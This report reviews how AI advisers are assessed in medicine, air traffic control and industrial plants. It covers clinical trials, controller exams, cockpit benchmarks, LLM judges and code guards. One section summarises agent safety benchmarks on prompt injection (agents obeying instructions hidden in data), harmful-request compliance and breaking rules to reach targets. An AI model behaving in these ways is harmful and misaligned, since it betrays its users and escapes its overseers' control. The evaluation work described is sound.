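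Agweyu and colleagues warn that the lack of a difference "should not be interpreted as evidence of safety equivalence". The confidence interval for death or hospitalisation is too wide to support that conclusion, running from 70% lower odds with the tool to almost double the odds. To demonstrate equal safety, researchers would have to decide beforehand how much extra harm would be unacceptable, then recruit enough patients to rule it out.

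### Two kinds of reviewer in Nigeria

A trial part-funded by the World Bank tested whether better-looking notes mean better care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. For each patient:

1. A community health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan.
2. An LLM commented on the plan, and the health worker revised it.
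3. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient independently, so the LLM's advice never affected anyone's care.
4. The physician compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

This design gets a lot of information from few patients, because each patient provides a plan with the LLM's help and one without.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after using the LLM, and said it had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians who had examined the patients found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and that share was less than one percentage point lower in the revised plans. Missing medicines became slightly less common, but useless tests became slightly more common.

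Academic physicians, who saw only the notes, reviewed 59 patients and found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. For the same patients, the clinic's physicians found a drop of about 4 points, which could have been chance. Abaluck and colleagues had picked these patients because the clinic's physicians had rated the original plan as especially harmful or the two plans as very different, so the 16-point drop does not apply to patients in general.

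The clinic's physicians were not necessarily right. Much of the disagreement was about patients with high blood pressure, for whom the academics valued extra treatment more. The academics may have been thinking of long-term risks, while the clinic's physicians may have doubted that patients would keep taking the pills. Laboratory test results depend less on opinion. The LLM prompted 27 extra tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and only one of each was positive. It also led health workers to drop 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. Patients were not significantly more likely to get the right treatment for these three conditions.

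The health workers were also poor at telling good advice from bad. Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 classify each recommendation by whether it would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. Health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would bring it closer and 34% of those that would move it further away.

The physicians who graded the notes in Kenya, like the academics in Kano, had not examined the patients, so some of the improvement they saw may be in how the notes were written rather than in the care. The health workers in Kano had different training from Penda's officers and used a different system, so the size of the effect there is weak evidence about AI Consult.

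Process measures are still useful because they change quickly and can reveal a problem, such as unresolved alerts, while there is time to fix it. An outcome measure is closer to what patients care about, but it can miss benefits. For example, finding a baby's heart defect may matter for decades without affecting whether he returns to the clinic within 14 days.

### A model several generations old

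The last patient joined the trial in July 2025. Nature Medicine received the paper that December, accepted it in early June 2026 and published it on 26 June. The review took about twice as long as recruiting the patients.

By then, OpenAI (2026) had removed GPT-4o and the original GPT-5 models from ChatGPT, both on 13 February. A successor to GPT-4o had therefore been released and withdrawn from ChatGPT between the end of recruitment and publication. GPT-4o was still available to developers at the time, so Penda did not have to switch. But by June, other researchers were testing GPT-5.5 on doctors' questions.

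Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time, and they expect newer models to reason better. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), which used written cases, supports this expectation. It compared five models with Kenyan doctors, most of them in their first year of practice. The models scored higher than the doctors in nine of eleven areas, and o3, the newest kind of reasoning model in the group, did best in most areas. For avoiding omissions, o3 averaged 4.68 out of 5 and the doctors averaged 2.58.

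A better model might change little at Penda. More than nine in ten red alerts already contained acceptable advice, and the larger problem was that officers did not act on it properly. A new model could help more by catching errors that now get a green tick, but it could also be too slow. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because it is awkward for officers to act on advice that arrives after they have explained the treatment to the patient.

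As with MAI-DxO, switching to a newer model would take little work, but researchers would then have a different system to assess. Some of the trial's findings would still apply, such as how rare treatment failure is and how many patients a trial needs. But researchers would have to recheck the officers' reactions as well as the advice, because officers may ignore more alerts if the new model raises more of them.

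### Safe and useful, or unproven

Those who ran the trial mostly found it encouraging. Alastair Denniston, a co-author, said it showed that AI "can be integrated safely into real clinical workflows". Mateen called the results "reassuring but also sobering", and is working to bring the tool to other countries. They argue that AI Consult is cheap, leaves decisions to the officer, improves the notes and usually gives sound advice. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinic does, so even a real improvement in care would barely change the failure rate. If clinics had to wait for a trial of 139,000 people, they might never use a tool that helps.

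The results can also be read more sceptically. The trial was designed to show fewer treatment failures and did not. Better notes may not mean better care, specific prescribing decisions hardly changed, and the review of the first version found harmful advice in one visit in 13. Nicholas Okumu, a Kenyan surgeon and AI researcher who was not involved, told Michigan Public that even approved AI can cause harm and that "oversight has to stay active".

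On this evidence, AI Consult is unlikely to cause frequent harm within two weeks, which is a weaker claim than the word "safe" in the paper's abstract. A large short-term benefit is also unlikely, but a modest one is plausible. That may justify using the tool in a clinic where officers have no senior colleague to consult, provided somebody keeps checking the alerts and the visits that got none. In Kenya, this checking falls largely to Penda, because the national medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

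## Air traffic control: examining software like a trainee controller

Clinical officers in Kenya had been using AI Consult for more than two years when its trial results came out, whereas researchers in UK air traffic control are examining software that is a long way from being used. Controllers have tools that predict flight paths and warn of possible conflicts, but as Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, no system in operation automates the decision about what to do next.

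Carvell and colleagues work on Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. They test AI agents with Machine Basic Training, a close adaptation of the exam NATS gives its new trainees. The agents control simulated aircraft instead of advising a person, but software that advised a controller would need the same judgement.

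### The course and the law behind it

New trainees at NATS take a five-month course called Area Basic. In class, they study subjects such as weather, aircraft performance and radio phrases. They control traffic in about 30 simulator exercises, with an instructor beside them and someone playing the pilots over a voice link. The fictional airspace resembles the busy airspace between airports. Instructors grade six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication and human factors.

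UK Regulation 2015/340 sets the legal requirements for controller training, and CAP794 organises them by type of air traffic control. An internal NATS document then assigns each requirement to a lesson or a test. Project Bluebird therefore started with a detailed description of good performance, based on legal requirements. A hospital assessing a drug assistant would have to write most of such a description itself.

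### Deciding what applies to software

Adapting the course still took a year. In 15 workshops, working controllers and instructors reviewed the 39 objectives, such as "Identify separation problems", that NATS tests in practical exercises, and decided which ones software should meet.

The exam keeps most of the objectives on safety, controlling, planning and coordination, but leaves out communication and human factors. An agent sends its instructions through a software connection, so the exam doesn't test whether it can use a radio or understand a pilot. It also excludes checking the identity of arriving aircraft and negotiating with a neighbouring sector to resolve a conflict. The developers can switch off the wind if an agent can't handle it. These are sensible simplifications for a first exam, but an agent could pass without showing it can cope with some of what makes real traffic difficult.

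The team then rebuilt the exercises in its own simulator. Developers can run the 30 or so practice exercises as often as they like, but the exam exercises are hidden, as they are for trainees.

### Checking the simulator and the examiners

Each exam exercise contains carefully planned conflicts. If an aircraft climbs slightly faster in the new simulator than in the one at the training college, a conflict might disappear. The team therefore fed the instructions from 46 exam runs by human trainees into its own simulator and compared the resulting flight paths with the recorded ones. Instructors suggested that the paths should differ by no more than 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally, which are half the minimum distances allowed between aircraft. In each of the three exercises, at least 92% of the aircraft stayed within these limits, and the team checked the others by hand.

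This test shows that the exam is a reasonable copy of the college's exam, but not how closely either simulator matches real flights. It also excluded aircraft that had received instructions the new simulator does not support. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which covers Bluebird's wider checks on its simulated airspace, describes the simulator as primarily a platform for developing agents.

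Carvell and colleagues also had to check how well the examiners agreed with each other. Instructors at the college scored 19 half-hour runs, some by trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors scored each run independently, which took at least 66 hours of watching. Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the raters rank the runs in the same order and close to 0 if their rankings are unrelated, was 0.64. The average correlation between instructors was 0.59. Both figures were far higher than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random, and instructors agreed about as well on agents as on trainees.

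That is reasonable agreement for such a complex judgement, but it applies only to the scores for individual runs. A single assessor makes the final decision to pass or fail a candidate, and the experiment did not test whether another assessor would decide the same way.

### Two agents take the exam

The exam consists of three half-hour runs. An instructor watches each one, grades every competency on a four-level scale and writes a report explaining the grades. The assessor then reads the reports together and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated error will rarely fail a candidate, but a repeated flaw in technique may. To pass, a candidate needs a satisfactory grade in every competency.

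Carvell and colleagues tested two prototypes: Hawk, which follows a decision tree, and Falcon, which uses optimisation. Neither is a language model. Hawk's developers wrote its decision tree after interviewing experts. For each aircraft, Falcon searches for an efficient route that meets the safety requirements.

The table shows whether the assessor marked each competency satisfactory:

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
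|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The written reports helped the developers improve Hawk by showing them what to change, which a score alone would not have done. In January, the assessor noted three cases in which an aircraft left the sector at the wrong height. The developers gave exit heights more priority, and in August every aircraft left at the right height. They also changed Hawk to spot conflicts earlier.

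However, some of the improvement may be specific to the exam. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three exam exercises, so Hawk may have retaken the same exercises its developers had received feedback on.

Both agents failed on safety, so LLMs are not the only systems that have difficulty meeting a controller's standard. Engineers can read every rule in Hawk's decision tree, which they can't do with an LLM, but it still took a human examiner to find that the rules weren't good enough.

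### Why an agent can fail on safety without a near miss

According to the safety comments that Carvell and colleagues quote, both agents kept aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically throughout, as the course requires. But the assessor noted one unsafe instruction by Hawk and six cases in which it had failed to "ensure separation".

Ensuring separation means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller never speaks to them again and things do not go as predicted. Suppose an aircraft at 30,000 feet needs to climb to 36,000. Another is flying level at 33,000, and their paths will cross in four minutes. At the usual 2,000 feet a minute, the first aircraft will be safely above the other within two minutes, so an agent tells it to climb straight to 36,000. If it climbs at only 750 feet a minute, perhaps because it is heavily loaded,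 it will reach 33,000 feet just as the paths cross.

A trained controller would clear one aircraft to 32,000 feet, wait until it had passed the other and then let it continue. If the radio failed in the meantime, the two would still be 1,000 feet apart.

When the climb goes as expected, neither method results in a near miss. A count of near misses covers only what happened, while the instructor also considers what would have happened if the pilot had responded slowly or the wind had changed.

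A count of zero near misses would also be very weak evidence here. By the $3/n$ rule, a 90-minute exam without a near miss is compatible with a true rate of up to two an hour. Failures to ensure separation are common enough to measure in a short exam. Hawk had six, or four an hour. But as with the stricter rule for AI red-teaming, assessors would need separate evidence to work out how many of these failures would lead to a near miss or a collision in real traffic.

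### What a pass would establish

Testing a new version of an agent now takes only 90 minutes of simulated traffic and some hours of experts' time. Most of the delay came earlier, from the workshops, the simulator and the checks on both. The exam is quick to repeat because it is small, but its three exercises can't cover many rare situations.

Even a full pass would be a modest achievement, since Area Basic is an early stage of training and trainees who pass must complete more before working as licensed controllers. NATS knows from experience how people who pass tend to perform later, but it has no such record for software. A person who handles three exercises well is unlikely to do something absurd in a fourth, whereas an agent might if the fourth contains a situation its rules do not cover.

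The exam also doesn't test how a controller works with an agent's advice. A controller who received Hawk's suggestion to climb through another aircraft's level would have to notice that the suggestion was not fail-safe, probably while handling several other aircraft.

### Language models that sound like controllers

In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on talking to pilots, which the Bluebird exam leaves out. They transcribed the 36 radio exchanges from a small Cessna's sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay. Each model received the pilot's real messages one at a time and replied as the controller.

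The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six open models. They tried five sets of instructions. The simplest only asked the model to act as a controller, and the most detailed gave it a long list of rules. They also varied whether the model saw a transcript of another flight, and whether the conversation so far contained its own replies or the real controller's. They ran every combination three times, which gave 540 conversations and 19,440 turns.

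GPT-5.5 then graded 4,500 of the replies from 1 to 5. The models averaged about 4.1 for using aircraft callsigns and for being concise, but only 2.1 for giving the correct instruction. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, scored 4.24 for callsigns and 2.86 for correctness. Giving the models the other flight's transcript made their replies more like a real controller's, but not measurably more correct.

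This combination is dangerous in an adviser because people may check fluent answers less carefully. But the 2.1 probably understates how well the models did. A human expert rescored 180 of the replies and gave them an average of 3.79 for correctness, compared with 2.89 from GPT-5.5. The expert, who could see GPT-5.5's scores, still rated correctness lower than callsigns and conciseness, so the gap between style and substance seems real, though its size is uncertain.

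The models also had no radar, live weather or list of nearby aircraft, all of which a controller would have. Without these, even an expert could not always have known the right instruction. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that better prompts can't supply this information and that future systems need a connection to live data. For now, they recommend keeping LLMs out of the control loop and using them for tasks such as drafting routine messages and supporting training.

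The models did worst with the longest set of instructions. After a pilot reviewed the models' early mistakes, the researchers had added rules to prevent them. With the full list, models often replied only "Roger". In one conversation, a model should have ended radar service and passed the aircraft on to Hayward with a new radio frequency, but it only acknowledged the message. Each "Roger" stayed in the conversation and made another more likely. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with the real controller's, the same model handled that exchange correctly. Testing single replies would have missed this problem. The added rules caused it, which illustrates Littlewood and Strigini's warning that fixes can introduce new faults.

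This evidence comes from one flight in one area, and the pilot's side of the conversation was fixed. A real pilot might have questioned an odd reply, which could have exposed an error or taken up time on a busy frequency.

### Emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs could carry out emergency procedures. Its 73 tasks cover two light aircraft, a single-engine Cessna and a twin-engine Piper, and include engine failures, fires, electrical faults and landing gear that will not come down.

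The model takes the part of the pilot who monitors the aircraft while someone else flies it. Yuan and colleagues left the flying to a human partly because of results such as those of Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PilotBench*, where LLMs predicted flight paths less accurately than specialised software, especially during climb and approach. A run goes as follows:

1. The model receives a short description of the problem from the other pilot.
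2. It reads instruments and sets switches, one call to the simulator at a time.
3. The simulator changes the aircraft's condition only if the necessary steps have taken place. The model can't simply declare that the engine is running. It has to set the fuel and ignition controls that would restart it.
4. The simulator records any breach of the safety rules, but does not tell the model.
5. The run succeeds only if every goal is met and there was no breach at any point.

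The 259 safety rules come from the aircraft's handbooks. During an electrical fire, for example, the pilot must not open the air vents until the fire is out. A model that opens them too early fails the run even if it closes them again.

Yuan and colleagues ran each task three times with each of 12 models, for 2,628 runs in total. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, at 72.6%, and the lowest was 12.3%.

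Most failures were omissions, as they were in NOHARM:

| Result | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Met every goal safely | 1,024 | 39% |
| Met the critical goals but not all the others | 1,068 | 41% |
| Missed a critical goal | 516 | 20% |
| Met every goal but broke a safety rule | 20 | 1% |

Scoring only critical goals, such as restarting the engine, would have raised the models' success rate from 39% to 80%. The safety rules made little difference to the success rate, because in all but 20 of the 296 runs where models broke a rule, they had also left something unfinished.

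The models were inconsistent as well. For 31% of model-task pairs, some of the three runs succeeded and others failed. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all three runs on only 53.4% of the tasks. Models often left out a step that they had completed in another run of the same task, so missing knowledge was evidently not the cause. An assessor who ran each task once could easily miss this inconsistency.

These results may underestimate what a purpose-built assistant could do, because Yuan and colleagues did not give the models the emergency procedures or a checklist. Some errors came from sensible general knowledge that was wrong for the particular aircraft. One model kept the standby battery off after an electrical fire because switching it off had been part of the fire procedure, although the task called for restoring power. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 40% of the time on the 20 tasks where several models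 made this kind of error, and 80% of the time on a comparison group. A RAG system that retrieved the right page of the handbook might prevent many of these errors, but it would not necessarily prevent a model from leaving out a step it has learned.

### Why there are so few real failures to test with

Every test described so far uses simulated emergencies or an ordinary flight. Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues (2025), in *AIRHILT*, explain that dangerous events are rare and that public datasets contain few of them. These events also depend heavily on circumstances such as airport layout, traffic and fatigue. An AI system that warns of runway collisions may therefore have few real examples to learn from or be tested on, and those may differ greatly from the next event it encounters.

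AIRHILT is a free simulator for testing such warning systems. It combines radio messages, camera images and aircraft positions, and covers six kinds of conflict:

- aircraft using the same runway
- vehicles on a runway
- animals on a runway
- aircraft on conflicting paths in the air
- airborne emergencies, such as bird strikes
- aircraft that do not broadcast their position

In one scenario, a controller clears a flight to land on runway 01, the pilot reads back runway 19, and the controller replies "roger" without noticing the error. The controller then clears another aircraft to take off from runway 01.

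Garib and colleagues tested an example warning system on runway conflicts like this one, running each type of conflict ten times. On average, the system gave its first warning 7.7 seconds after the conflict began, and speech recognition took 5.9 of those seconds. An airliner landing at 70 metres a second covers about 540 metres in 7.7 seconds. Whether the warning comes soon enough depends on how far apart the aircraft are. Garib and colleagues note that nobody has properly specified how fast or accurate such systems need to be.

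Simulated scenarios can show how a system handles a known situation. To turn that into an accident rate, an assessor also needs to know how often the situation occurs:

$$\text{accident rate} = \sum_i f_i\,q_i$$

Here $f_i$ is how often situation $i$ arises, and $q_i$ is the chance that it ends in an accident despite the system and the people using it. Simulation can help estimate $q_i$, but $f_i$ has to come from real operations. Suppose an uncorrected readback error leads to a runway conflict once in 100,000 flights, and one in ten of these conflicts ends in an accident. That makes one accident in a million flights. If the conflict really arises once in 20,000 flights, the accident rate is five times as high, and running more simulations would not reveal the difference.

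The sum also leaves out any situation nobody thought to simulate. In the 2002 Überlingen collision, a controller told one crew to descend while their aircraft's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb. A scenario that tested only one source of advice would not have contained that conflict.

Even $q_i$ is uncertain without tests on real pilots and controllers, because a warning prevents an accident only if someone acts on it in time. Garib and colleagues had not yet run controlled studies with either group, and they acknowledge that their camera images differ from real ones. Laboratories with full pilot and controller workstations offer more realistic tests, but they are expensive and need working professionals, whose time is limited.

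### What aviation regulators require

Neither the EU nor the UK appears to have binding aviation rules specifically for AI that advises controllers or pilots, but general aviation law still applies. Under Regulation 2017/373, which applies in both, an air traffic service provider must assess the safety of a change to its systems before introducing it, whether or not it involves AI.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal for specific rules on AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal is meant to prepare for future requirements on AI that assists people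 or works in a team with them.

These specifications are generic. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* says that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to write them into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's list of regulations to amend includes those on controller licensing and air traffic services. In September 2026, EASA (2026) still presented the specifications as a proposed amendment. Meanwhile, developers can consult EASA's nearly 300-page guidance on machine learning, which is not binding.

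The UK Civil Aviation Authority published *Building Trust in AI* in 2024. Carvell and colleagues plan to discuss with the regulator a more formal way of assuring AI controllers, so passing Machine Basic Training currently gives an agent no legal standing.

AI that plans traffic has reached use sooner than AI that separates aircraft. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began limited use of a system called SMART around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026. SMART combines about 200 streams of data to predict congestion and recommends changes to schedules and routes hours or days ahead. It does not control aircraft, and FAA staff must review its recommendations. A bad recommendation is more likely to cause delays than a collision, although it could send too many aircraft to one controller. *Concerns fly as AI is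 integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) reports that many experts are sceptical about how the FAA is introducing SMART.

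## Proposals for faster assessment and the cost of waiting

Project Bluebird spent a year adapting an exam that an agent can now take in 90 minutes. Most proposals for faster assessment would shorten the preparation. An assessor might reuse an existing test, automate the grading, restrict the system so there is less to test, or release it in stages and collect evidence along the way.

### Ready-made benchmarks

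Running a published benchmark takes hours or days. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks that test whether AI agents act safely, all but two from 2024 or later, and compares twelve models on four of them. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the data it reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to reach a target. The table gives the share of unsafe results for five of the models.

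| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

A buyer who looked only at AgentDojo would choose Grok 4.20, even though its AgentHarm results would be a reason to avoid it. Across all four benchmarks, the rankings were no more alike than random ones. Kendall's W was 0.10, compared with 0.64 for the air traffic instructors.

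The AgentDojo column needs checking, though. AgentDojo and InjecAgent cover the same risk, but three of the most capable models failed against every AgentDojo attack and none of the 50 InjecAgent attacks. Li and colleagues attribute the AgentDojo result to capable models following all instructions, including planted ones, but that should apply to InjecAgent too. Reversing the AgentDojo scale by mistake would produce the same pattern. If that happened, Grok 4.20 would be the worst or second-worst model on all four benchmarks, and the rankings would conflict much less. There is no other sign of such an error, but someone should repeat the comparison before relying on it.

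Some disagreement between the benchmarks is expected because they measure different risks. Gemini's scores on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, for example, can both be right. An assessor could therefore pick a benchmark that matches the hazard, if such a benchmark exists. But 34 of the 40 benchmarks use simplified test environments, only two weight failures by severity, and none focuses mainly on whether an agent behaves consistently when someone rewords the task.

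A benchmark also needs to define what counts as safe. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 agent benchmarks and found that 61% gave the agent no safety requirements at all. Another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only 9% had rules specific enough to check. In one benchmark, the agent was supposed to refuse one question about a sales lead on privacy grounds but answer another that was almost identical.

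Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 pairs of tasks with exact rules for *EpiSEM-Bench*. For example, the same payment request appears once where the spending limit allows it and once where it does not, so an agent cannot do well by always paying or always refusing. They then hid facts such as the limit from the agent. All ten models took fewer prohibited actions when they could ask for the missing facts, but some often failed to ask. A RAG assistant also lacks facts it needs when its search misses a passage. The tasks cover areas such as finance and travel, so a hospital would still have to write its own.

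### Checking advice against a plant's own limits

*ADMITBench*, by Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) at the company Refiant and Imperial College London, starts from the rules of one particular plant. It argues that a correct diagnosis can still lead to dangerous advice, so an assessor should judge the proposed action separately. The adviser's answer goes into a structured record that lists the action, the diagnosis, the evidence and the checks made. A program then compares the record with a profile of the plant.

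Take a tank in which a chemical reaction gives off heat and a water jacket carries the heat away. The temperature is rising, and an LLM correctly diagnoses a loss of cooling. It advises the operator to open the cooling valve fully and keep feeding in chemicals, citing a coolant flow meter. In this invented case, the profile marks that meter as unreliable, and the plant's procedure says to stop the feed first. ADMITBench puts the advice through five gates:

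| Gate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Is the record complete and valid? | Pass |
| T1 | Is the evidence sound? | Fail: the meter is unreliable |
| T2 | Does the adviser understand the hazard? | Pass |
| T3 | Do the procedure and the adviser's authority allow the action? | Fail: the feed must stop first |
| T4 | Does the plant stay within its limits in a simulation? | Fail: the tank overheats after eight minutes |

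Failing any one of ADMITBench's gates rules advice out, however good the rest of it is. Advice that passes them all gets a weighted score in which evidence counts for 15%. Without the gates, advice based on worthless evidence could still score 0.85 out of 1.

Advice to stop the feed, check a second meter and call the supervisor could pass all five. Checking, holding and escalating count as proper answers when the evidence is poor or the system lacks authority. Some plants might let the system propose corrective actions for a person to approve, while others might let it only explain and recommend checks.

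Once a profile exists, a program can check thousands of pieces of advice and repeat the checks after every model update. It can also detect an omitted step if the procedure lists that step. But engineers have to write the profile, and a wrong limit in it produces wrong verdicts. Misra and colleagues have released two profiles, one for a reactor and one for a distillation column, but have not yet published results for any model. The gates also do not test whether an operator would notice bad advice.

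Chemical plants already have written procedures, alarm limits and hazard studies that their engineers could start from. Hospitals have protocols too, but few clinical decisions have limits as definite as a tank's maximum temperature.

### Automated judges

An automated judge can grade thousands of answers overnight. Its grades can come close to a physician's on a narrow task with clear criteria. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model sorted a chatbot's answers to surgical patients' questions into four categories and chose the same category as the physicians 93.1% of the time.

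LLM judges agree less with experts as the task becomes less structured. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reviewed 49 studies and found that agreement was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documents but mostly 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. Some of the lower agreement arises because clinicians also disagree with one another about complex cases. The evidence is limited, since 13 of the studies involved no human experts and the rest involved a median of three.

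High overall agreement can also hide the errors that matter most. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, AI judges reviewed chatbot replies to people at risk of suicide. They caught 77% to 85% of the replies that clinicians had rated as potentially very harmful, so even the best judge missed about one in seven. Older and smaller models did much worse in *CLExEval*, a study by Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026). Four of them passed 48% to 100% of answers that physicians had rated as wrong, although the models had been given the correct diagnosis.

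LLM judges detect errors in an AI agent's work much better when they can see more than its final answer. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors such as tenfold overdoses and skipped laboratory tests in the work of an AI agent that handles patient records. Six LLM judges assessed each faulty run and its correct version separately. When they saw only the final answer, they flagged more than half of the correct runs and could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. When they also saw the agent's actions and the data it had received, they flagged 7% of correct runs, and they flagged faulty runs 68 to 81 percentage points more often than correct ones.

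Together, the judges and a rule-based checker caught 97% of the planted errors. But the checker's rules cover much the same kinds of error that Ghafouri planted, so it would probably do worse on errors nobody had foreseen.

Judges are particularly bad at detecting omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared clinical notes that had one error with versions that had none. Judges gave the flawed note a lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was something added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where chance would give 50%. Changing the instructions or having judges vote did not solve the problem. Having the model first list the facts from the consultation and then look for each one in the note helped, but the better of two such methods caught only 37% of omissions. NOHARM's judge also worked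 from a list, which probably helped it.

Adding more AI judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent ones, because they made the same mistakes. The best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges also overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they mark shared errors as correct.

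Judges can still save a great deal of time if they screen answers for experts instead of replacing them. Without a judge, a hospital needs 3,000 answers and 500 hours of expert reading to test a limit of one dangerous answer in 1,000. Now suppose a judge catches 80% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 6% of safe ones. Because it misses some, the hospital needs more answers:

$$\frac{3{,}000}{0.8} = 3{,}750.$$

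But the experts read only the 225 or so that the judge flags, which takes less than 38 hours. If none of those is dangerous, the hospital has met its limit. With a judge that catches only 37% of dangerous answers, the hospital would need about 8,100 answers and 81 hours of reading, still far less than 500 hours.

The 80% figure is the weak point. The hospital has to measure it using known errors of the kind its own assistant makes. If the judge and the assistant tend to miss the same errors, the true figure could be far lower, and the clean result would be misleading.

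Models can also help review safety cases, which can exceed 500 pages for an air traffic control system. But *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) found that the models of the time sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to be useful, so people still had to check the reviews.

### Fixed rules that block certain actions

Another way to save time is to make some failures impossible, so nobody has to measure how often they happen. For the drug assistant that gets one in ten questions about children wrong, a few lines of ordinary code could read the patient's date of birth from the record and send every question about a child to a pharmacist. The assessor would then check the code and the dates of birth instead of thousands of answers.

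Hong and colleagues studied how widely such rules can be used. They examined 126 requirements for three AI agents: an airline's customer service agent, a car's voice assistant and a medical records assistant. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of them (74%), mostly by checking a request before carrying it out. When the agents had only written instructions, they broke at least one of these rules in 20% to 78% of tasks. The code made such violations impossible, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

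The medical results are less impressive. Code could enforce 34 of the 57 requirements that an LLM had written. Hong and colleagues did not implement ten of those 34 because they lacked the medical knowledge, such as the right units for each drug. Code also could not reliably stop an agent from inventing information or make it use common sense.

Blocking an action does not guarantee that the agent then does the right thing. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah (2026) tested two smaller models on airline and retail tasks. Safety checks stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. Hong and colleagues used stronger models and told the agent why each request had failed, which may explain their better results.

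Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and rated most of the main findings in this field as very uncertain. They see translating requirements into formal rules as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, LLMs preserved the intended meaning in only 25% to 34% of translations, so people still have to write or check the rules.

Using another AI model to block unsafe actions avoids some of that work but gives up the guarantee. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested such guards on whole computer tasks, and the best one reduced unsafe completions from 17 to 15 out of 45.

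Blocking a recommendation from a decision-support system can cause staff to omit needed treatment. If the code stops a dose recommendation at three in the morning, the nurse still has a patient to treat. The hospital must therefore provide someone for the nurse to call, and the assessor must check that this person answers.

### Staged release

A hospital can also let some people benefit while the assessment continues. It might first run the tool silently alongside current practice, then try it with a small group, extend it to randomly chosen staff, and finally monitor everyone.

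Silent running tests a system on real cases without affecting anyone's care. The Massachusetts hospitals that ran Epic's new sepsis model this way could count its false alerts before any reached a nurse, but they could not learn how nurses would respond to the alerts.

A small pilot can show how staff respond to a system's alerts. In the first month of its quality-improvement study, Penda learned that officers often left red alerts unresolved, and it could then coach them. But a pilot involves real patients, and an infant died during that month after several red alerts that the officer may never have seen. Somebody needs to watch a pilot as it happens, as well as analysing the data afterwards.

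If a hospital cannot train everyone at once, it can draw lots to decide who goes first, which creates a fair comparison at little extra cost. Penda's main comparison of randomly chosen officers took seven weeks, which was long enough to detect a drop in errors in the notes but far too short to detect a small change in patients' health.

The $3/n$ rule suggests how quickly to expand. After $n$ uses without a serious failure, the next $m$ uses could still bring up to about

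$$m \times \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3m}{n}$$

serious failures. A hospital that wants to keep this number to three should make each stage no larger than all the clean use before it. Starting with 300 uses, ten doublings would take it to 307,200. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior opinion should give each doubling only a 50% chance of staying clean, so the hospital should expect to stop and fix something along the way.

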